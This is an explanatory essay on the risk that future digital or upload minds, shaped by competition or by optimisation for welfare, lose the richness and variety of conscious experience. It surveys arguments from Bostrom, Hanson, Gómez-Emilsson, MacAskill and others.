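# The Loss of Rich, Subtle and Varied Experience as a Long-Term Risk

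## What it means for experience to be simplified

Some philosophers and futurists worry that the far future could contain many minds, perhaps happy ones, and yet lack most of the kinds of experience people have today, such as what it feels like to see colours, taste food, be in a mood, grieve or enjoy a joke. Future people may be able to select, copy or redesign minds for efficiency or happiness, and experiences that serve neither purpose could disappear. "Qualia simplification" is a descriptive label for this change, not an established technical term. It covers a fall in both the richness of experiences and the number of different kinds. The subject belongs to ethics and the theory of value. Its main questions are how the loss could happen, whether it would be bad if total wellbeing did not fall, and whether anyone could undo it.

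Suppose that a few thousand years from now a hundred billion people live as software. Their ancestors were copies of human brains. Over many generations engineers trimmed these minds, partly because smaller minds were cheaper to run and partly because people who fretted less reported better lives. They removed music early, since it took a lot of processing and the people who gave it up did not miss it. Nobody mourns, because nobody forms the sort of attachment that leads to mourning. These people have no sense of smell or humour, and they never feel homesick or embarrassed. All they feel is a steady, mildly pleasant absorption in their work, and a slightly warmer feeling when a piece of it comes out right. If asked, they would all truthfully say that their lives were going well.

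Nobody in this future suffers or wants it to be different, and with enough people it contains more happiness than the whole of history so far. People disagree about whether anything is wrong with futures like this. *The Saturation View* (Forethought, 2026), in which the philosopher William MacAskill draws on work with Christian Tarsney, compares a world of very diverse, excellent lives with a world of the same size in which everyone lives a copy of the single best of those lives. MacAskill finds the world of copies impoverished. Many readers thought it was the best possible future, and in his replies to comments MacAskill calls that "totally fair" and admits that his view probably won't move them much. People who feel that the contented workers have lost something may find it hard to say what, because the usual complaints (pain, injustice, early death) do not apply.

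### Terms

In the broad sense, qualia are the felt qualities of experience. *Qualia* (Kind 2026) gives the examples of stubbing a toe, sipping fresh coffee and watching the Northern Lights, each of which has a distinctive feel. Some philosophers use the word more narrowly, for properties that are non-physical or impossible to put into words, and a few of them deny that such properties exist. Michael Tye points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* that one can reject qualia in the narrow senses and still accept them in the broad sense. The worry that experience could be simplified depends only on there being qualia in the broad sense.

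A kind of experience is a class of experiences that feel alike, and an occurrence is a single case. Two strangers who enjoy a first cup of coffee on the same morning have two occurrences of one kind. Philosophers often call these "types" and "tokens". In *The Value of Consciousness*, Kriegel gives the example of sadness. Through empathy I might come to feel a sadness exactly like yours, but I cannot feel your own episode of it.

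It is hard to say how finely to divide experience into kinds. Tye describes two close shades of red, red-17 and red-18. A person looking at a red-17 rose knows what that shade is like, but if shown both shades later, cannot reliably pick the one that matches the rose. If experiences of the two shades are different kinds, then kinds of experience presumably come and go all the time without anyone noticing, and that is no catastrophe. The worry is about much broader kinds, about as broad as grief, humour or hearing music.

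Richness is the amount of distinguishable felt content and structure in one experience. Walking through a busy street market is richer than staring at a blank wall. *Sources of richness and ineffability for phenomenally conscious states* equates richness with the amount of information in a conscious state, but a single number may obscure differences between kinds of richness. Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, separate perceptual richness from evaluative richness, which concerns conscious feelings of good and bad. Within vision, they distinguish how much an animal can take in at once, how many differences it can detect, and how well it sorts what it sees into categories. An animal may do well on one of these and badly on another, so there may be no answer to which of two animals has the richer experience.

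A person's experience can also be perceptually rich but evaluatively poor. In *Consciousness and Moral Status*, Shepherd imagines an expert wine taster, Koharu, whose emotions have gone flat. She still recognises every feature of an excellent wine, but to her "there's nothing good about it".

Variety of experience is a property of a whole population of minds. It depends on how many kinds of experience occur across the population, how evenly they occur and how much they differ from one another. Livermore (2024), in *Valuing Diversity*, gives the example of a candy shop that sells only licorice, which would not become more diverse if the licorice were better. Livermore says that diversity of experience is likewise not a feature of any individual's experience and can be observed only by looking at the whole system.

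Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience feels. A warm bath has positive valence, nausea has negative valence, and nostalgia seems to have some of each. Welfare, or wellbeing, is how well things go for an individual. A good friendship raises it, and a toothache lowers it. Many philosophers think welfare depends on more than valence, such as getting what one wants.

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. The total view is an axiology on which one outcome is better than another if and only if its sum of welfare is greater. For example, it ranks a town of ten thousand contented people above a town of five thousand equally contented people because the larger town contains twice as much contentment.

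A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer, whether engineers built it from scratch or copied it from a brain. It is like a program that someone moves from an old laptop to a new one, except that it would have experiences.

### Four different losses

"Losing experience" can mean at least four things. Consciousness may disappear altogether, leaving only things that experience nothing. Some kinds of experience may disappear while others continue. Each experience may become less rich. Or all minds may come to have the same experiences. The contented workers have lost many kinds of experience, much of the richness of the rest, and most of the differences between one person and another, so these meanings are easy to confuse, and short cases help distinguish them.

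Take consciousness first. Kind describes a woman called Zoe and her "zombie twin", a molecule-for-molecule duplicate without qualia. When the twin stubs her toe she winces and says ouch, and feels nothing. Suppose that duplicates like this replaced a random half of humanity overnight. Half the world's minds would have gone dark, but no broad kind of experience would be missing, and the remaining people would have experiences as rich and as different from each other's as before. (If duplicates replaced everyone, every kind would vanish too. Loss of consciousness is independent of the loss of kinds only while it is partial.)

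Suppose that bats and all other echolocating animals die out. Philosophers often use bats as an example of creatures whose experience humans cannot imagine. If bats are conscious, a kind of experience disappears with them, but human experience stays as rich and varied as it was.

Experience can become less rich without losing any of its broad kinds. Shepherd compares a composer or music critic with a small child, both listening to a Debussy étude. Both enjoy it and may be moved by it, but the expert can hear and evaluate it with much more subtlety. If everybody's senses and feelings became as coarse as the child's ear for Debussy, people would still listen to music, grieve and laugh, each in their own way, but there would be less in each experience. In a more schematic case, Shepherd describes one creature with four subtle capacities (touch, sight, hearing and emotion) and another with the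 same four plus smell and senses for temperature, electric fields and bodily damage, all of them crude. The second creature has more kinds of experience, but the first has richer ones. Richer experiences aren't always better, though. Shepherd suspects that the child's game of tag is a better experience than the composer's game of squash.

Sameness without the other losses is harder to imagine. One example would be people who live for millions of years and all go through the same experiences in the same order: a childhood, a first love, a bereavement, decades at sea, decades of chess, and eventually everything that human beings have ever felt. Every kind of experience would still occur, as richly as it does now, but each mind would duplicate every other. MacAskill's monoculture, a world of identical lives, is the more familiar version. In practice it would also lose kinds of experience, because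 one ordinary life, however good, leaves out most of what happens in other people's lives.

All of this differs from suffering, which is negative valence. The contented workers do not suffer, and a cruel future could be full of varied and finely detailed misery. It also differs from extinction, since minds remain, possibly more of them than ever. Total loss of consciousness comes closest to extinction, even if a society of zombies went on trading and building. Kriegel discusses an offer imagined by the philosopher Charles Siewert, in which a deity will satisfy most of a person's desires if that person agrees to become a zombie. Kriegel then changes the offer so that after a week the deity kills the zombie, replaces it with a different one, and carries on satisfying the original person's desires. The changed offer seems no worse for the person, and Kriegel's explanation is that their life,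 in the sense that matters to them, had already ended. Someone who loses humour or the finer points of music is still alive in that sense, so it is less obvious what has gone wrong.

### The assumption that experience has value

The worry about losing experience rests on the assumption that experience has non-derivative value. Shepherd explains this term with the example of fried okra. The taste is good in its own right, while the fryer is good only because it leads to the taste. The argument also requires that some future minds be conscious, but it does not depend on any particular theory of consciousness.

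Kriegel supports the assumption with a hypothetical choice. In one option, a medical procedure turns you into a zombie overnight but keeps your thinking and motivation working as much like before as possible. In the other, you stay conscious but have considerably more frustration and pain than pleasure from then on. Kriegel expects most people to choose the unpleasant life, as long as the pain is not overwhelming, and infers that they value being conscious in itself, whether the experience is pleasant or unpleasant.

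Not everyone accepts this. Neil Levy, whom both Kriegel and Shepherd discuss, argues that if welfare consists in satisfied desires, consciousness contributes rather little to it, because what satisfies a desire is usually a fact about the outside world. Levy also finds it very hard to judge how much a zombie has lost, since it still responds to colour and music. Andrew Lee's objection, which Kriegel reports, matters more for simplification. Lee holds that only the experience of pleasure and pain has value in itself and that all other experience is neutral. If so, removing music, smell and humour from a mind makes it worse off only if it ends up with less pleasure or more pain.

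Kriegel's choice does not refute Lee's view of the particular kinds of experience. A person might refuse the procedure because being conscious at all is worth a great deal, and still not care which kinds they go on to have. Shepherd's account is a stronger challenge. Shepherd agrees with Lee that an experience has value only if it involves feeling, which is why Koharu's wine tasting now has none. But on this account, how much value an experience has depends on its whole character. The first coffee of the day is good as a combination of pleasure, the smell of those particular beans and the anticipation of caffeine. Grief without any awareness of who had died would be bad, though far less bad than real grief. Shepherd calls such combinations "thick" experiences. If their value belongs to the whole, an engineer who removes the smell and keeps the pleasure cannot be confident of having kept everything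 good.

This seems right as a description of how people value coffee and mourn the dead, but it does not show that a plainer pleasure could never be as good. *Mind and Value*, a research agenda from the Global Priorities Institute, lists as an open question what role, if any, complexity and richness play in the importance of experiences that matter for reasons other than their valence.

### The argument in four premises

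The case for treating simplification as a long-term risk runs as follows.

1. *Selection or optimisation of minds could remove kinds of experience.* This needs a mechanism, that is, some reason why the minds that spread, or that designers prefer, would have fewer kinds of experience than people have now.
2. *Some of those kinds, or their variety, have value.* A defender has to show that something good disappears even when the minds left behind are content.
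3. *More of what remains does not make up for it.* This needs a limit on substitution, so that extra contentment or extra people cannot simply compensate.
4. *The loss could be permanent.* Here the defender must explain why later minds would be unable to recover the missing kinds, or would never want to.

Experience might be simplified through competition, as in the evolutionary scenarios of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, or through a deliberate search for the best experience, ending in a universe full of "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Digital minds would make either much easier, because engineers could edit them and copy them exactly. Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts for *Futures with Digital Minds*. The median estimates were 90% that such minds are possible in principle, 65% that they will be created by 2100, and 20% that they will emerge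 by 2030, though Caviola and Saad warn that the sample may over-represent people who already thought digital minds likely or important. The Global Priorities Institute asks whether it might be desirable to engineer minds that run on gradations of positive feeling alone, without grief, dread or remorse.

Most of the philosophical disagreement is about premises 2 and 3. One can defend premise 2 by considering each kind of experience separately, arguing, for example, that humour is good and that each of the contented workers is arguably worse off without it. Or one can appeal to variety across the whole population, in which case a world might improve even if nobody in it is better off. *The reified referent*, a forum reply to MacAskill, rejects this second defence, holding that no change can make a world better if no individual gains from it. It allows that variety may still be useful as a means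 to other things.

Premise 3 is a separate claim. A person could regret the end of humour and still think that a thousand times as much quiet contentment would make up for it, and on the total view some amount always would. A defender of premise 3 therefore has two options. One is to give up the total view, for example in favour of MacAskill and Tarsney's Saturation View, on which further near-duplicates of an experience add less and less value. The other is to argue that the contented workers' lives contain less welfare than the workers believe, and that adding more such lives would not make up the difference.

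Without premise 4 there might still be a loss, but it would be more like a dark age than a permanent narrowing of what minds can feel. If people a few centuries later could find out what music had been, want it, and rebuild the capacity to hear it, most of the future could still include music. The contented workers are worse off because, although they may have recordings of every symphony, they have no reason to play them, and without the capacity for musical experience they could find only patterns of numbers in them.

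## How competition between minds could remove experience

The engineers who trimmed the contented workers' minds did so partly to save on running costs. Cost alone could lead to the same loss. Suppose that minds have to pay for the computers they run on, that those who earn more can make more copies of themselves, and that an hour of music costs as much to run as an hour of paid work. Minds that skip the music will then become more common, even if nobody dislikes music or plans its removal.

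In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) develops this idea in detail. He argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that further evolution will probably lead somewhere good because past evolution produced consciousness, language and reason. The evolutionary record is biased evidence for this view. Even if life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, all observers would find themselves on the other planets, looking back on a long run of success. A trend can also hold for a very long time and then stop. Bostrom focuses on scenarios in which organisation keeps getting more complex and intelligent but the things people value disappear, and he sets aside sudden extinction and futures in which life becomes less complex.

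### The outsourcers and the drudges

Both of his scenarios involve uploads, which are digital minds copied from human brains. In "The Mindless Outsourcers", some people upload and make many copies of themselves. Researchers learn to isolate modules of these minds, such as the one that does arithmetic, and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and therefore earn more, so there is pressure to standardise. Uploads then start to pay for work they used to do themselves. There is little point in keeping your own arithmetic module if you can rent a better one whenever you need to do your accounts. The same applies to finding the right words, and eventually to decisions about your own life, once you can hire an executive module that scans your goals and manages your assets accordingly.

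Some uploads would rather keep their faculties. Bostrom compares them to people who grow their own vegetables or knit their own cardigans. They are less efficient than their competitors and lose out over time. The result is an economy of interlocking modules, richer and more intelligent than anything that exists today, in which possibly nobody experiences anything. Bostrom calls this "an uninhabited society". He is worried about the loss of experience rather than the absence of biological humans, since he thinks a mind on silicon matters as much as one made of neurons. He compares the structures in such a society to corporations. Most people assume that a corporation has no consciousness beyond that of the people in it, and they have no qualms about closing it down when it benefits nobody.

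The step from outsourcing to unconsciousness is the weakest part of the scenario, because a colony of modules might be conscious. A corporation is a loose arrangement of people who talk to each other, but modules with high-bandwidth connections might form something more like a brain, which also has parts that do different jobs. Minds also may not divide so neatly into separate modules. Bostrom allows that an arithmetic module may have to fit a particular language module, and both of them a particular executive module, in which case the most efficient unit could be about the size of a human mind. But he sees no good reason to be confident of this. Human-type minds may be the best design only for creatures that cannot copy their mental parts or send them elsewhere.

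In the other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers stay conscious. People now enjoy humour, love, art, sex, dancing, philosophy, parenting and sport for their own sake because these tastes helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. If the activity that pays best in future is repetitive labour aimed at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure", minds that do nothing else will multiply faster than minds that also make time for leisure. This scenario is closer to qualia simplification than the first, because the workers lose whole kinds of experience but keep some, whereas the outsourcers lose consciousness altogether. The workers need not be miserable. An employer who found that mild contentment raised output would want contented workers, and the result would resemble the society described at the start.

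Bostrom does not predict either outcome. He says there is no strong reason for or against assuming that evolution leads this way by default, and he aims to replace the Panglossian view with agnosticism. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he still treated it as a possibility. According to *Superintelligence 18*, a reading guide to the book, he argues that artificial minds may in the long run lack consciousness if being conscious is not the most effective way for them to earn wages.

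### Why human pleasures might be a passing phase

Bostrom describes human nature as being in evolutionary disequilibrium, by which he means that people's drives evolved under past conditions and do not maximise reproduction under present ones. For example, hardly any men donate to every sperm bank that would accept them, though this would give them more children. If technology and society stayed as they are, he would expect people to evolve a direct desire for descendants or an instinctive aversion to birth control. Culture might produce such attitudes sooner. He mentions the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control, whose women have nine children on average.

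Biology slows this adjustment, because a couple can have only about one child a year and the child takes about 15 years to mature. Uploads could reproduce almost instantly, and each copy would be an adult from the start. Bostrom suggests that their population might double in days or less. At one doubling a day, a single upload would have more than a billion copies after thirty days. No economy can keep up with that, because even settlers who spread out in every direction at the speed of light would gain resources only in proportion to some fixed power of the time elapsed, which exponential growth eventually overtakes. Average income would then fall until most minds could not afford to copy themselves often. A guaranteed minimum income would not prevent this, since the scheme would go bankrupt unless somebody also limited copying.

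Poverty matters here because it leaves less room for habits that don't help people compete. The economist Thomas Malthus argued that population growth would keep workers poor. Incomes have risen over the last two hundred years, which seems to refute him. Bostrom attributes the rise to the economy growing faster than the population, which was possible because people reproduce slowly and don't want all the children they could support. The surplus pays for things like concerts and holidays. *Wireheading Done Right* (Gómez-Emilsson, 2016) calls the present "the Age of Spandrels", a name borrowed from the writer Brian Tomasik. In evolutionary biology, a spandrel is a by-product of selection for something else. The idea is that love of films or philosophy is a by-product of earlier selection, and that people can indulge it for now because resources are plentiful.

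In *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012), Sotala thinks that human minds stay human partly because people cannot merge their brains, rewrite their desires or copy the best workers. Technology may loosen these constraints, and as each one goes, minds that have dropped some human trait get a chance to outcompete those that keep it. Sotala illustrates how much could be lost with a 1967 experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman put a strand of viral RNA in a dish with the raw materials it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The RNA no longer had to make protein coats or do anything except replicate, and the strands that copied fastest took over. After 74 generations, the original 4,500 bases had shrunk to 220. Fish in dark caves lose their sight in a similar way, because growing eyes takes a lot of resources.

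The RNA in Spiegelman's dish only had to be copied, whereas uploads in an economy would need many abilities, so competition is unlikely to reduce them to a twentieth of their complexity. The example does show that a feature can disappear quickly once it stops contributing. It is less clear whether love and humour would stop contributing, especially as people had both long before they had modern incomes.

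### Whether showing off would keep play alive

Bostrom addresses this difficulty. People danced and joked in the Pleistocene, so modern disequilibrium cannot explain why they do so. These behaviors may instead be costly signals. A peacock's tail is such a burden that only a healthy peacock can sustain a splendid one, so the tail reliably advertises health. Wit and dancing may advertise qualities of mind and body in the same way. If uploads also needed to impress each other, play, and perhaps even consciousness, might survive as signals.

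He has three doubts about this. First, many displays in nature attract mates, and uploads can reproduce without mates. Second, advanced minds might find ways to prove their worth that use fewer resources. Professional lenders already rely more on bank statements than on designer suits and Rolexes, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would have even better evidence. Third, many extravagant displays have no value in themselves. In the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, in the American Northwest, competing chiefs had huge amounts of wealth destroyed in public. Uploads might keep showing off, but with displays like these rather than anything like poetry.

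These doubts seem reasonable, but they do not rule out display. Loyalty is harder to audit than a bank balance, and people who work closely together care about it. The economist Robin Hanson, who has thought about upload societies in detail, expects uploads to keep displaying their abilities and loyalties, though less than people do now, because uploads would be poorer and know each other better.

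### Hanson's happier version

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) agrees with much of this economics but is far more cheerful about the result. His "ems" (short for brain emulations) are uploads. He expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware and utilities, once about a thousand scanned humans compete for jobs and a thousand useful mental tweaks exist. Ems might work twelve hours per subjective day, and most would be temporary copies that end after a short task.

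Although ems are poor, they need never feel hunger, pain or sickness as poor peasants did, and they spend their leisure in spectacularly beautiful virtual worlds. Many are married, many are religious, and they may sing together more than people do now. Work groups under pressure swear and tease each other. Productive people tend to be happier, so Hanson thinks the em world does well on the utilitarian measure of how many creatures find their lives worth living. He asks readers who dislike this world to try to see it from its residents' point of view before disowning them.

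Hanson expects people to be able to copy brains while still understanding them poorly, so they will be able to tweak the copies, which he calls ems, but not reorganise them. Ems are therefore unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely, though their inclinations towards art, sex or parenting may weaken. The most entrenched features would last longest, including those that support social interaction. If Hanson is right, nobody will be able to take minds apart and trade the modules, so the outsourcing scenario could not begin. The all-work scenario would happen only in part, with less art but no loss of the capacity to respond to it.

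But ignorance of the brain may not last. Hanson himself suggests that the em era could end within a year or two of ordinary time, though this would be much longer for ems, who typically run about a thousand times faster than humans. Research would also become easier. Scott Alexander points out in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) that scientists could run controlled trials on thousands of copies of one mind and restore any they damaged from a backup.

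Alexander thinks that small tweaks would be bad enough. Stimulants already help people focus. A simulated stimulant, confined to one region of the brain and with no body to harm, could keep a worker's attention from drifting, and an employer who controlled the worker's reward centres could go further. He imagines people who never think, or want to think, about anything except the precise task in front of them, and he sees almost no interesting difference between their world and one in which unconscious machines trade with each other for ever. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), raises an objection that applies even without tweaks. He says Hanson infers what ems will be like from what humans are like, although only a tiny, hand-picked sample of humans would be copied. He asks why employers wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal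 life.

Hanson's reply to the review, *Alexander on Age of Em* on Overcoming Bias, accuses Alexander of valuing leisure over work so much that people who are focused on their work no longer seem human, conscious or morally valuable to him. The criticism is fair, because concentrating on a hard problem is an experience, often a good one, and Alexander offers little reason to doubt that such workers would be conscious. But Hanson is defending the worth of the experiences that remain, and one can agree with him and still regret the loss of the others. His own forecast also has fairly little variety. Most wages go to copies of the thousand most productive people, competition reduces the variety of products, and ems care less about variety than people do today. Each em's life might be worth living even if the population, however large, consisted mostly of variations on a thousand personalities.

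### Pure replicators

Hanson's ems still care how their lives feel, but Gómez-Emilsson asks what would happen if some competitors did not. He defines a "pure replicator" as an intelligence that is indifferent to whether its own conscious states, or anyone else's, feel good or bad. It puts all its resources into surviving and reproducing, even if that means constant suffering, which gives it an advantage over competitors that use some of theirs to make the world better. A pure replicator may be conscious and look ordinary. He suggests that a colleague who takes modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, to maximise income may already be turning into one. In the em world, he expects competition to eliminate smiling if it uses energy and attention without raising output.

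*The Universal Plot* (Gómez-Emilsson, 2017) puts the argument more formally. In its model, an agent chooses a system, such as a computer, a brain or a copy of somebody's mind, to carry out certain tasks. For each task, *e* is how efficiently the system does it and *v* is the valence of the system's state while doing it. The agent gives each result a score *U*(*e*, *v*), weights the scores by how often each task comes up, and picks the system with the highest average. For an altruistic agent, *U* goes up when *v* goes up. For a pure replicator, *U* depends on *e* alone, so it always picks the most efficient system. When that system is not also a happy one, an altruist may have to choose between kindness and efficiency, and will grow more slowly if it chooses kindness.

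The competitive disadvantage need not be large. Suppose two populations start at the same size and reinvest everything they earn, but indifference makes one's growth factor 1% higher than the other's in each round of copying. After a thousand rounds, which would take less than three years at one round a day, that population would be about 21,000 times as large as the other.

Gómez-Emilsson lists seven background assumptions, several of which are contested. They include the claims that consciousness is in principle quantifiable, that the valence of an experience depends on its mathematical structure, and that all of us are in some sense one consciousness (a view called open individualism). He acknowledges that the existence of valence as an objective, computable property is highly controversial, and that open individualism "sounds crazy at first". His argument about selection doesn't depend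 on most of these assumptions. It requires that some experiences feel better than others, which few people deny, but it doesn't require a formula for how much better.

The argument relies on universal Darwinism, the claim that natural selection works at every level of organisation. This is more doubtful for uploads than for animals, because selection needs variation. Bostrom notes that uploads could check every copy against the original before running it, which would practically eliminate random mutation. He does not think this would be enough to prevent variation, since minds also change as they learn, grow and acquire new abilities, and only a completely static society could prevent all such change.

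The formal version also leaves out richness and variety. It measures only valence, so an agent could be perfectly altruistic by this definition and still replace every mind with one that had a single, very pleasant feeling. A concern for richness or variety would need its own term in *U*, and acting on it would put the agent at a further competitive disadvantage.

### Whether experience does useful work

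All of this assumes that experience puts a mind at a disadvantage. If experience helps minds do things, competition could preserve it. In *Why is anything conscious?*, Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica (2024) argue that it does help living things. An organism has to stay alive, so it must sort its situation into good and bad before it can sort the world into objects. A bacterium moves towards glucose without any concept of glucose. A larger organism has many such attractions and repulsions at once, and on this view complicated mixtures of them make up qualities like the colour red or the smell of coffee. The paper places the beginning of felt experience in creatures that can distinguish their own movements from movements around them, as a housefly must in order to navigate. It also argues that a human without felt qualities would have to do the same things less efficiently, and so could never be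 a philosophical zombie, an exact copy of a conscious human that feels nothing.

Bennett and colleagues measure how much an organism's policy (roughly, its way of responding to the world) restricts its possible futures. They count the futures in which the organism remains viable and how many of those the policy leaves open, then subtract the base-2 logarithm of the second number from that of the first. If there are 1,024 viable futures and the policy leaves 256 of them open, the restriction is 10 − 8 = 2 bits. If the organism also has a built-in category that it can never revise and does not need for survival, and this category rules out half of the 256, the restriction rises to 3 bits. They prove that a fixed commitment of this kind always increases the restriction if it rules out any viable future that would otherwise have stayed open. The best learner would therefore start with nothing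 fixed except good and bad, and construct everything else from there.

The theorem describes how a good learner should represent the world, but it doesn't show that a signal for "good" has to feel like anything. That further conclusion requires accepting that felt qualities simply are complicated patterns of valence. Bennett and colleagues mostly make the conditional claim that if qualia are such patterns, then efficient organisms of this sort have them. Someone who thinks a signal could guide behaviour without being felt can accept the theorem and still worry as much as before about the uninhabited society.

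Even if they are right about qualia, the protection is limited. Their claim concerns living, self-organising systems, and they say that natural selection favours felt experience often, not always. Where the environment is very predictable, they think it may be more efficient to hard-code behaviour, as in single-celled protozoa. A nematode can learn, but according to them there is nothing it is like to be one. Work to improve the eighth decimal place of an output measure sounds about as predictable as work can be. So even if consciousness is useful in the way they describe, it might stop being useful when minds do one narrow job in controlled conditions. A general need to adapt might preserve only experience on the level of a housefly's, without anything like humour.

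Social life gives richer minds a better chance of surviving competition. Bennett and colleagues argue that meaningful communication requires each side to model how the other will interpret it, and that long-term trust requires a sense of oneself as persisting through time. In one example, a speaker must send a single yes-or-no message to a listener who may take it literally or reverse it. Without information about the listener, the speaker succeeds at most half the time. After one test signal, the speaker can succeed every time. An economy of uploads would need communication and trust, so the abilities behind gossip, loyalty and embarrassment might remain useful. This fits Hanson's expectation that the social parts of the mind would last longest. However, direct inspection of minds could reduce the need for trust, and minds might be able to have these abilities without the feelings that now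 accompany them.

Evidence from animals is also limited because, as Gómez-Emilsson points out, evolution could try only those brains that it could reach from the existing gene pool. Engineers could try others. A fully optimised brain might not need consciousness, or consciousness might be far more powerful when used well. Which of these is more plausible depends partly on what consciousness is. If it consists in running certain algorithms, a different algorithm that gives the same answers with less computation might lack it. If it depends on the physical material, even the same algorithm might lack it on different hardware. Gómez-Emilsson discusses David Pearce's suggestion that consciousness involves quantum coherence and gives brains a computational advantage. Selection would then tend to preserve consciousness, but Gómez-Emilsson admits that on the face of it the theory seems "exceedingly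 unlikely".

Useful feelings would not necessarily be good ones. In the best case Gómez-Emilsson imagines, degrees of pleasure are the most efficient way to process information, and competition fills the universe with bliss. In the worst case, only degrees of pain are useful. He expects that pleasure and pain would each be useful for some tasks.

Consciousness probably contributes something, given how closely feeling and behaviour go together in animals. It is at least as likely that the most productive minds would not need everything that people can now feel. Competition therefore looks more likely to reduce the range of experience than to eliminate it. This makes premise 1 of the argument, that selection could remove kinds of experience, easier to defend than the claim that society could end up with no conscious beings.

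### Changing what pays

Bostrom calls minds that keep consciousness and hobbies "eudaemonic agents" and says they could lose in two ways. They could run out of resources and die out, or they could survive, perhaps without shrinking in number, as an ever smaller fraction of the population. He regards even the second outcome as a disaster, because their competitors would use up space and matter that could have supported better lives. The difference between the two outcomes matters more to someone worried about which kinds of experience survive, because a few million people who sang, joked and mourned would preserve all of those kinds, however many minds elsewhere did nothing but work.

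Screening out the drudges in advance would not work, in his view, because some people alive today would happily give up leisure and copy themselves if they could, and there is no practical and ethical way to remove them. He would instead tax outsourcing and subsidise minds of the eudaemonic type. This is better than a ban because outsourcing would still happen where it was most productive, and unfeeling agents could be useful as long as they did not crowd everybody else out.

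Bostrom thinks it would be risky to rely on individuals to spend their own money on a life worth living. The more powerful agents might rob the others or reach unclaimed parts of space first. Eudaemonic agents might change their values over time or have offspring with different ones. Their survival is also a public good, so a million people might all want it but spend their money on something else, because each realises that their own contribution makes almost no difference.

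A single country could not solve this, because its taxes would make it less productive than its rivals, and it would eventually have to drop the policy or fall behind. Bostrom therefore concludes that only a "singleton" could control evolution, meaning a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level and no external competitors. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance, a superintelligent machine, or even a widely shared moral code that included means for its own enforcement. The conclusion is less drastic than it sounds because the definition is so broad. For instance, if some eudaemonic agents joined the winning coalition in a war on terms that guaranteed their safety and that nobody could later break, Bostrom would count the resulting alliance as a kind of singleton.

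He also acknowledges that a singleton would reduce some risks but increase others, such as the risk of an oppressive regime becoming global and permanent. He treats what anyone should promote now as a separate question. Sotala doubts that a singleton would work and expects all such efforts to fail.

Gómez-Emilsson proposes making the exploration of conscious states profitable, as a way to avoid both a singleton and unrestrained competition. People already spend a great deal on music, films, novels and drugs. Explorers could look for valuable states and sell the knowledge of how to reach them, which would make a wide range of experience an economic asset. To stay functional, the explorers would redesign their own reward systems so that each kind of euphoria made a different kind easier to reach. His two imaginary examples, Link and Leona, are always happy but never stay in one kind of happiness.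 They are energetic and highly motivated in the morning, have strange and creative experiences in the afternoon, and relax completely at night, which makes the next morning's energy easier to feel.

Gómez-Emilsson says that for a strategy like this to last, it has to do well against other strong strategies, do well among its own kind, and resist strategies designed to exploit it. Cooperation between explorers would meet the second condition. For the third, he hopes that a thorough knowledge of consciousness would make the explorers hard to outwit, and he would admit only benevolent people. The first condition is the hardest to meet because it depends on people buying new experiences, which a society of pure replicators would not do at any price. He therefore urges people to build the market while there is still demand.

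That demand depends on the surplus that unlimited copying would destroy. An upload near subsistence who pays for an unfamiliar kind of delight has less left for making copies, so the customers would become rarer along with the explorers. Gómez-Emilsson comes close to conceding this in the later essay, where he says that environments that reward altruism may produce less efficient minds than those that don't, and that the more efficient minds could take over. He suggests looking for environments in which the reward is so deeply built in that no similar environment could exist without it, but he does not identify one. The market for experiences might therefore only delay the process, unless something also limited copying.

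Either remedy would also require someone to decide which experiences deserve support. Link and Leona's routine includes no grief or boredom. A world government could protect its citizens from drudgery and then devote everything it had saved to the one pleasure it judged best.

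## How seeking the best experience could leave only one kind

Even a careful, well-meaning government might remove more kinds of experience than competition would. Suppose its officials face no competitors, want the future to be as good as possible, and accept the total view. They must decide which experiences to produce with a fixed stock of matter and energy. Competition tends to preserve experiences that help minds work or get along with each other, but officials looking for the single best use of resources would have no reason to keep any kind of experience they ranked below the best.

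### A gain of a tenth of one per cent

Suppose the officials have 1,000 units of resources and know of 1,000 kinds of experience. One kind yields 1.001 units of welfare per unit of resources, and all the others yield 1.000. If the officials put everything into the best kind, they get 1,000 × 1.001 = 1,001 units of welfare. If they spend one unit on each kind, they get 999 + 1.001 = 1,000.001. On the total view, they should give up 999 kinds of experience for a gain of about 0.1%, and they should do the same even if the best kind yielded only a millionth more than the others.

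This happens because the example assumes constant returns. If the welfare from each kind instead grew with the square root of the resources spent on it, the officials would do best to divide the resources almost evenly, with about 1.002 units for the best kind and slightly less than one for each of the others. But returns can diminish within a single life without diminishing across lives. A tenth cup of coffee is less enjoyable than the first because the same person has already drunk nine, while ten people who each drink a first cup may all enjoy it equally. Similarly, a second copy of a happy mind takes as many resources to run as the first and contains as much welfare.

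A reader of MacAskill's Forethought essay asks whether several ways of living might be equally good uses of resources. If so, on the total view, the officials could keep them all without losing any value, but they could also keep just one. Exact ties also seem unlikely if the officials can compare a very large number of designs precisely.

Uncertainty about which kinds of experience have value gives variety only limited protection. Suppose that exactly one of ten kinds has any value, and each is equally likely to be the one. If the officials put all 1,000 units of resources into one kind, they have a 10% chance of producing 1,000 units of welfare. If they divide the resources equally, they are certain to produce 100. Anyone who dislikes risk would divide them, but the expected welfare is the same either way. If one kind's chance rose to 11%, officials who cared only about expected welfare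 would put everything into that kind.

The best kind might also be ahead by much more than 0.1%. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) mentions a survey in which people compared the most intense experience of their lives with the second most intense. More than half said that the first was at least twice as intense. The survey is weak evidence about what future minds could feel, since it relies on memory and measures intensity rather than welfare per unit of resources. But if the best kind yielded two units of welfare per unit of resources and the others one, putting all the resources into the best kind would produce 2,000 units of welfare, while dividing them evenly would produce 1,001. A person who would happily give up 0.1% of the available welfare to keep the other 999 kinds might hesitate to give up half.

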